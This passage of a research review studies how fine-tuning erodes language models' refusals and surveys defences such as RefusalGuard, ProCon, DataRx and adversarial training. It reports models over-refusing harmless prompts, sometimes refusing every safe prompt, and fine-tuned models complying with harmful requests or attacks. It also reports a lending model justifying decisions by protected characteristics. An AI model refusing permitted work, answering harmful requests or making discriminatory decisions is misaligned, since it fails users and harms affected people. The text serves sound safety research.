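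Other models didn't fit that explanation. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B in any of the nine languages made it comply with more harmful requests in English. Only four of the languages made it comply with more harmful requests in the fine-tuning language itself. Qwen3-0.6B usually complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. It also complied with fewer harmless ones, so the training may have damaged the model in general.

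Before fine-tuning, the models usually complied with fewer harmful requests in other languages than in English. A model with a poor command of a language can fail to help without refusing, so this lower compliance doesn't show that requests in those languages started further from the boundary and crossed it because their margins fell faster.

Other evidence suggests margins are smaller in languages with little training data. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three larger models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in rare ones, such as Yoruba and Khmer. Harmful requests in the rare languages also scored lower along the models' harmfulness direction. If fine-tuning lowered all margins equally, the harmful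 requests still refused in those languages should be among the first to be answered. Aziz and colleagues didn't fine-tune the models, so this is still a prediction.

There is less evidence on categories of harm. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after training on reasoning and medical tasks. Harmful replies increased in all 11 HEx-PHI categories, and most in three, including fraud and deception. Requests in those three categories may have started closer to the boundary between refusal and answering, approached it faster during training, or both. We can't tell which from the number of harmful replies.

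Vennemeyer and colleagues plotted separate curves of attack success rate during fine-tuning for requests phrased as role-play, phrased as encyclopaedia articles, and translated into Zulu. Such curves can show which wording the model stops refusing first on average. To find out why, researchers would need the margins for the same request in each wording.

### Requests that cross back

A request can also cross the boundary between refusal and answer more than once. The practice of following individual examples through training comes from research on image classifiers. In 2018, Mariya Toneva and colleagues counted a "forgetting event" each time a classifier began to misclassify a training image it had previously classified correctly. Some images had several forgetting events, while others had none.

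Language models also switch back and forth between right and wrong answers during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tracked answers to reasoning problems across eight checkpoints. On average, models answered up to 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly at some earlier checkpoint but incorrectly at the last one. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss many of these changes.

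In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can lose a large group of answers and then regain them. They taught a model facts about two sets of invented people, then trained it on facts about new people, with answers that overlapped only with those for the second set. The model's recall of facts about the first set collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and later declined slowly.

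Palit and colleagues reproduced this in a simple two-layer network, where each fact has an input vector made of a part that all facts share and a part of its own. If the shared part has strength $\alpha$, training on new facts moves the internal representation $h$ of every old fact at almost the same velocity,

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' representations. This common shift favours the new answers and hides the old facts. The shift shrinks once the network has learned the new facts individually, because the network's normalisation layer forces a trade-off between the shared and individual parts. Changes specific to each old fact continue to build up and cause the later decline.

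Refusals might follow a similar pattern. Nearly all of them begin with the same few words, so a common shift towards the openings of helpful answers would lower their margins by similar amounts, and the requests with the smallest starting margins would cross first. Differences in coupling would matter more later, once the changes specific to each request had built up. If the common shift later shrank, that would also help explain why harmful replies sometimes become more frequent early in fine-tuning and less frequent afterwards. But Palit and colleagues studied facts, and nobody appears to have looked for this sequence in refusals.

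### Counting flips in both directions

An overall refusal rate can hide crossings because movements in opposite directions cancel. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for accuracy. If $G$ answers go from wrong to right and $L$ from right to wrong among $N$ questions, the accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = 100\,\frac{G-L}{N}$$

percentage points. For refusals, $G$ is the number of requests that go from answered to refused and $L$ the number that go from refused to answered. Here is an invented example with 100 requests of each kind.

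| Requests | Refused before | Refused to answered | Answered to refused | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 25 | 1 | 66 |
| Borderline | 28 | 4 | 26 | 50 |
| Harmless | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 120 | 30 | 30 | 120 |

The overall refusal rate is 40% both before and after fine-tuning, but 60 of the 300 requests switched between refused and answered. The fine-tuned model answers more harmful requests and refuses more borderline ones, so it handles both kinds of request worse than before.

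Because the same requests are used before and after fine-tuning, we can use a paired test such as McNemar's, which ignores requests that didn't switch. If fine-tuning had no systematic effect, a switch would be equally likely in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as the 25 to 1 among harmful requests would be less than one in a million. Across all 300 requests, the split is 30 to 30, so the test would detect no systematic effect.

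Some requests flip between refused and answered by chance. If a model refuses a request with probability $p$ and we sample one reply before training and one after, the two outcomes differ with probability $2p(1-p)$ even if training changed nothing. This probability is 50% for a request on the boundary, which the model refuses half the time, and 18% for one it refuses nine times in ten. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) handles a similar problem in multiple-choice tests by counting gains and losses separately and subtracting the number expected from guessing. For refusals, researchers could test the unchanged model twice and use the number of flips as a baseline.

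### An experiment to test the crossing order

A direct test would track a fixed set of harmless, borderline and harmful requests through fine-tuning without changing their wording. Several hundred of each kind would be enough to cover a wide range of starting margins. The set should also include some requests in several wordings and languages, so that researchers can compare margins for the same content.

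The researchers would record every request's margin before fine-tuning and at frequent checkpoints during it. Early checkpoints matter most, because harmful data can remove refusals very quickly. The researchers would also sample replies to check whether a margin of zero still corresponds to a refusal rate of one half. They could count a crossing only if the margin stays on the new side for two checkpoints in a row, which would exclude brief fluctuations. They should also record when requests cross back.

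Researchers would also need to repeat each training run with different random seeds. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on Dolly five times. After four passes through the data, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. Part of that difference comes from random sampling of the replies. If the order in which requests change sides also varies greatly between seeds, no measurement of the original model can predict it well.

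Fine-tuning the same model on at least two datasets would help separate the effects of margin and coupling. The starting margins don't depend on the dataset, so if the order in which requests change sides differs more between datasets than between seeds, the rates at which the margins change must be responsible. If the order is the same, either the starting margins dominate or the same requests are vulnerable to each dataset.

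Many requests will never cross during the experiment. Leaving them out would make crossings look too early, and treating the last step as their crossing time would be wrong too. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, solves this problem. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of requests that haven't crossed by step $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right),$$

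where $d_j$ requests cross at step $t_j$, out of $n_j$ that were still being followed and hadn't yet crossed.

For example, suppose we follow ten refused requests across several runs. Two cross at step 100, three more drop out when their run ends at step 200, and one of the remaining five crosses at step 300. The estimated share still refused after step 300 is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Counting the seven requests with no recorded crossing would give 0.70, because that treats the three that dropped out as still refused at step 300.

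The final step is to compare three predictions of the order in which requests change sides, based on the starting margin $m_i$, the rate $r_i$ and the ratio $m_i/r_i$. A suitable score is the share of request pairs that each prediction puts in the right order. The rate must come from the first few steps or from a separate run, because a rate calculated from the whole run would already reflect when each request changed sides. If the ratio predicts no better than the margin alone, coupling has little effect on the order. If all three predictions do badly, the margins probably don't fall steadily enough for a first-order prediction.

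### Can models report their own shifts?

Asking a fine-tuned model how its behaviour has changed would take much less work than tracking hundreds of requests. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tested this approach on 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that others had published. They scored each version's replies to 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and compared the scores with the original model's. They then asked each version whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

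They also trained two adapters, small added modules that help a model answer such questions. One was a standard LoRA adapter, and the other, DAIA, receives the output of the original weights and the change made by fine-tuning as separate inputs. For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict the right answer from the model's internal activations. The table shows the share of correct answers for fine-tuned versions that weren't used in training, first for familiar categories of harm and then for new ones.

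| Method | Qwen3, familiar | Qwen3, new | Gemma 3, familiar | Gemma 3, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always the commonest training label | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Model without an adapter | 12.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
| Classifier | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| LoRA adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

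Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing in every column. Qwen3's 12.9% is too low to be due to chance. The model may have strongly favoured one wrong answer or often given replies that didn't fit any label.

DAIA did better, but it beat the strategy of always giving the most common label by at most 8 percentage points. That strategy scores well only because one label is so common. On macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally, DAIA's advantage was much larger for Qwen3 on familiar categories (57.9 versus 26.2). But for Gemma 3 on new categories, DAIA scored 26.3, below the 31.3 expected from random guessing.

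An adapter can therefore give a rough first indication of which categories to test, at least for Qwen3. It can't show the order in which requests change sides, because Yoshida and colleagues measured the average change in each category. A report of unchanged behaviour on fraud could be correct even if the model had started answering some fraud requests and refusing others.

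## Can refusals be kept in place while a model learns something new?

Several methods can keep the attack success rate (ASR) fairly low during fine-tuning, often with a loss of only a few points of accuracy on the new task. But a model that refuses everything also has a low ASR, and few of the studies check for over-refusal. To judge a method, we need to measure harmful compliance, over-refusal and performance on the new task in the same model.

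*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) sorts these methods by whether they control changes to the model's weights, representations or replies. Each choice implies an explanation of how models lose refusals. For example, limiting changes to the representations should preserve refusals if drift in those representations causes the loss, but it should help much less if fine-tuning mainly disrupts the readout, as Guo and colleagues argue.

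### RefusalGuard

RefusalGuard, by Asif and Amiri, controls the representations. It starts from a refusal cone in the original model, whose perpendicular directions are the columns of $B_0$. Besides alignment with these directions and their drift, Asif and Amiri measured interference, the part of an update $\Delta h$ to a harmful request's representation that lies along the original directions:

$$\text{interference} = \frac{\|B_0B_0^\top \Delta h\|}{\|\Delta h\|}.$$

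The table shows how these changed in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Checkpoint | Alignment | Drift | Interference | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 7% |
| Unprotected | 200 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Unprotected | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 41% |
| RefusalGuard | 200 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 9% |
| RefusalGuard | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 12% |

All three measurements change along with the ASR, but so would anything else that changes steadily during training. Interference is also only a rough estimate, because Asif and Amiri calculate $\Delta h$ as if training adjusted the harmful request's representation directly. The representation's actual movement depends on how strongly the request is coupled to the training examples.

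RefusalGuard freezes the original weights and trains small modules that edit the representation at chosen layers, an approach called representation fine-tuning (ReFT). Each edit has the form

$$\Delta(h) = R^\top(Wh + b - Rh),$$

where training sets $R$, $W$ and $b$, and $R$ has only a few rows. The loss penalises the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \text{average of } \|B_0B_0^\top \Delta(h)\|^2.$$

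This average covers only the training requests, which may include no harmful ones. The penalty can still protect refusals of harmful requests, because every edit is a combination of the rows of $R$. If training makes those rows perpendicular to the refusal directions, no edit can move any request along those directions.

The best evidence that the penalty works comes from varying only its weight, $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 cut the attack success rate from 41% to 12%, while the score on useful tasks fell only from 78.1% to 77.2%. At 0.5, the attack success rate was back to its original 7%, but the task score fell to 74.9%.

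Asif and Amiri also trained Llama on maths problems, medical questions and general instructions. The ASR was 33% to 40% with LoRA and 3.5% to 5.5% with RefusalGuard, but Llama scored about 2 points lower on the new tasks with RefusalGuard than with LoRA. After training on ten harmful examples, the ASR was 69% to 75% with LoRA and 0.9% to 2.0% with RefusalGuard, but scores on three tests of general ability were 6.5 to 9 points lower with RefusalGuard.

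An attack success rate of 0.9% to 2.0% is suspiciously low because it is below the original model's 7%. A method that only preserves refusals shouldn't make a model safer than it was, especially after harmful training. The two figures may come from different tests, or the model may have started refusing more requests of every kind. Asif and Amiri don't report an over-refusal rate that would settle this.

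The harmfulness ratings also conflict with the attack success rate. After the harmful training, the RefusalGuard model refused 99% of AdvBench requests, yet 21% of its replies received a maximum or near-maximum harmfulness rating. Either the ratings are unreliable or many replies began with a refusal and then complied. With LoRA, 67% of replies were rated that harmful, so RefusalGuard still helped by this measure, but much less than the attack success rate suggests.

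### Anchoring the refusal direction

The method in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, called ProCon, lets LoRA change the weights but penalises movement along the original refusal direction $r$. For every token of the training replies, it compares the representation $h_t$ during training with the representation $h_0$ before training:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers, tokens}} |r \cdot h_t - r \cdot h_0|.$$

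The direction turns most sharply at the start of training, so a second version applies a strong penalty for the first few passes through the data and then removes it. The researchers trained three chat models on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 examples from Alpaca. They measured the attack success rate on plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

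| Training | Llama-2-7B ASR | Task accuracy | Llama-3-8B ASR | Task accuracy | Qwen2-7B ASR | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.6% | 5.7% | 73.6% | 18.9% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary | 61.2% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 76.6% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 safety examples added | 35.3% | 66.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Constant light penalty | 28.8% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 76.4% | 36.3% | 74.8% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5% | 66.4% | 37.9% | 77.0% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
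| Early penalty and safety examples | 12.9% | 67.0% | 9.2% | 76.2% | 17.6% | 76.0% |

The penalty had almost no effect on task accuracy. On Llama-2, the penalty and the safety examples each reduced the attack success rate (ASR), and using both reduced it further. On Llama-3, the constant penalty alone did little, but adding safety examples lowered the ASR to 12.5%. The researchers didn't test safety examples alone on Llama-3 or Qwen2, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed to the best results for those models. They also didn't measure over-refusal.

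Penalising only the last layer was less effective than penalising every layer. For Llama-2, the attack success rate was 48.3% with the last layer alone and 28.8% with all layers. This is some evidence that the damage is not confined to the final layer. But the penalty is a sum over layers, so including all of them also makes it stronger.

### Can a fixed constraint hold?

RefusalGuard and ProCon both use directions computed once from the original model, as does the remedy for guard models by Hossain and colleagues. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a constraint on activations with a fixed constraint on weights. The second constraint uses the inputs $X$ that a weight matrix receives when the original model processes harmful prompts. It then projects each update $\Delta W$ so that

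$$\Delta W X = 0,$$

which means the matrix gives the same output as before for those inputs.

According to Springer and colleagues, projections of this kind protect only temporarily, because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path back into the sensitive directions. This can happen if only the initial gradient is perpendicular to those directions, but not if the method projects every update, since the weights then never move along the blocked directions. The remaining risk is that the sensitive directions themselves change during fine-tuning.

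Two weights, $a$ and $b$, are enough to show this. Suppose both start at zero and the refusal loss is

$$\tfrac12\lambda(b-ca^2)^2.$$

Near the start, only $b$ noticeably affects the loss, so a fixed constraint would keep $b$ at zero and let $a$ change freely. As $a$ grows, the sensitive direction turns from $(0, 1)$ to $(-2ca, 1)$ and the loss rises to $\tfrac12\lambda c^2a^4$. With $b$ still at zero, doubling $a$ multiplies the loss by 16. A method that kept recomputing the direction could let $b$ follow $ca^2$ and keep the loss close to zero. Springer and colleagues recommend tracking the sensitive directions this way.

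A fixed constraint becomes less effective as the refusal directions turn, but it still has some effect. If all the directions turned equally, RefusalGuard's final drift of 0.11 corresponds to an angle of 27°. An edit of length 1 that avoids the original directions could then still move a request by up to 0.46 (the sine of that angle) along a current one. Without protection, the directions turned by about 46°, and the limit would be 0.72.

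RefusalGuard doesn't change anything above the last layer it edits, so the later layers process that layer's representations as before. A projection on the weights can keep each layer's output exactly the same for the recorded prompts if it covers every matrix that training changes. The first layer's output stays the same, so the second layer receives the same input, and so on through the network. If training also changes unprotected matrices, the inputs can change, and $X$ then no longer matches them.

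ProCon's results suggest that the constraint may be needed only early in training. A strong early penalty worked better than a constant light one, and keeping a very light penalty afterwards changed the attack success rate by at most about 3 points, sometimes increasing it. The early penalty required extra training, about four more passes for the Llama models and sixteen for Qwen2. Running the same method once with the original directions and once with directions recomputed during training would test fixed constraints directly.

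### Mixing in safety examples

Adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data doesn't require knowing where the model stores refusals, but the choice of examples matters a great deal. In *DataRx*, Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every hundred task examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

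| Safety data added | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by type of harm | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, selected by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, made all three models less safe than adding nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisy examples are responsible. Restricting the choice to refusals of harmful requests removes most of the harm in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, as the third row shows. DataRx applies the same restriction and then ranks the examples by

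$$\text{score}(x) = R(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x, y_{\text{own}}).$$

Here $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the refusal in the dataset, $y_{\text{own}}$ is the model's current reply, and $R$ measures how much more the representation of a request and reply resembles those of known refusals than those of harmful answers. A high score means the model doesn't yet refuse the request. Under coupling, these examples should help most, because their prediction gap is larger.

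Task accuracy usually changed by no more than about 2 points. Over-refusal is a bigger problem. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of safety data mixed into maths training, a lower attack success rate generally came with more refusals of safe prompts in XSTest, so at least some of the improvement probably came from the model refusing more broadly. Adding more safety data sometimes raised the attack success rate again.

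Training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks can limit the spread of refusals. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult harmful prompts, with and without an equal number of these harmless ones. Adding the harmless prompts raised the attack success rate on the WildJailbreak test from 2.1% to 5.1%. In this experiment and a similar one with random harmful prompts, it also reduced refusals of harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks from 74–84% to 30–51%, and of plain harmless prompts from 32–36% to 14–17%. This placed the boundary better, but the model still refused far too many harmless prompts.

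*Safety for Whom?* reports a similar trade-off for political persuasion. Training on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts reduced over-refusal near the boundary but slightly increased the number of harmful requests the model missed.

### Better boundary or broader refusal?

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, examined why a model might give fewer harmful answers after training. The boundary between refused and answered requests may be better placed, or the model may refuse more requests of every kind. Refusal may also now depend on a different part of the network, which would be hard to see from the replies alone.

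They trained two versions of the base model Mistral-7B with LoRA. One learned only from ordinary conversations. The other also used R2D2, a method that trains the model to refuse attack prompts while an automated search keeps improving those prompts. Because the base model had no safety training, this experiment shows a model acquiring refusals while it learns to chat, rather than keeping old ones.

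At each checkpoint, Lan and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) for a fixed set of attacks and the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts. For some R2D2 checkpoints, three people also rated replies to 60 harmless prompts on a scale from 0 to 2, without knowing which checkpoint had produced them.

| Step | Ordinary ASR | Safe prompts refused | R2D2 ASR | Safe prompts refused | Clearly helpful replies |
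|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.5% | 6.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 58.8% | 7.6% | 3.5% | 66.4% | 15% |
| 500 | 57.8% | 7.6% | 25.0% | 22.8% | 25% |

At step 50, the R2D2 model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, but it also refused every safe prompt and gave no useful replies, so its safety came from broad refusal. As it became more helpful, it also answered more harmful requests. Tests that used the same fixed attacks at every checkpoint understated this increase. With new attacks generated for each checkpoint, the ASR rose from 0% at step 50 to 41.5% at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500.

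To check whether the refusal mechanism had moved, Lan and colleagues searched each checkpoint for directions that influence refusal without greatly disturbing replies to safe prompts. The best candidate was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100, but in the first layer at steps 250 and 500. To test whether these directions affected behaviour, they removed three of them from the first layer at step 500. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 25.0% to 0%, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 22.8% to 96.8% and the average helpfulness rating fell from 1.12 to 0.42. The intervention therefore made the model refuse more broadly without improving the boundary between refused and answered requests.

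The same kind of intervention at step 50 reduced refusals of safe prompts from 100% to 0%, but every reply rated for helpfulness was empty or nonsensical. Someone looking only at refusal rates would have concluded that the over-refusal had been fixed.

The study also casts doubt on drift as a measure of lost safety. By step 500, the refusal-related directions had turned by up to 53° in ordinary training and 43° in R2D2, but the largest change in behaviour with R2D2 had happened by step 50. The two angles are only roughly comparable because the researchers selected the candidate directions separately for each kind of training.

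### Comparing methods on the same models

Most studies test a method on their own fine-tuned models with their own judge, so their results are hard to compare. Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library that runs many methods through the same tests. They used LoRA to fine-tune four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, for 16 combinations in total, and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests.

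The average refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on maths data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on the general instructions in Dolly lowered it by 26 to 44. Programming data lowered it by only 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B but by 64.5 in Llama-3.2-3B, so the kind of data alone is a poor predictor of how much the refusal rate will fall.

The next table compares three ways to restore or protect refusals. Task arithmetic adds the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and a reference model to the fine-tuned model's weights. SafeGrad alters the gradients during fine-tuning. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the fine-tuned model further to make harmful replies less likely.

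| Model and new data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, programming | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

SafeGrad has an easier starting point because it repeats the fine-tuning from the original model, while the other two methods repair a damaged one. In nine of the twelve results, the model refused harmful requests more often than the original did. It may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may refuse more requests overall. Seth and colleagues warn that the average refusal rate can't distinguish these cases, so SafeTune reports over-refusal separately.

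The methods' effects on the new task also varied widely. SafeGrad raised Llama-3.1-8B's maths score by 8.9 points compared with unprotected fine-tuning, while a repair method called SCRUB reduced it to zero. Several other methods that act during fine-tuning barely improved on ordinary training and didn't work across model families.

Testing safety on a single set of harmful requests can be misleading. After training on medical data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of the HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of the AdvBench requests. Averaging results across several test sets reduces the dependence on any one of them, but it can hide differences this large.

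General tests can also miss the harm that matters most in a particular job. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending decisions, the share of replies that justified a decision by a protected characteristic, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. These percentages fit a test of 24 prompts, which would mean a rise from 16 replies to 23. After the researchers repaired the weights and adjusted the representations, the model refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning, but 83.3% of its replies to the lending prompts still contained such justifications.
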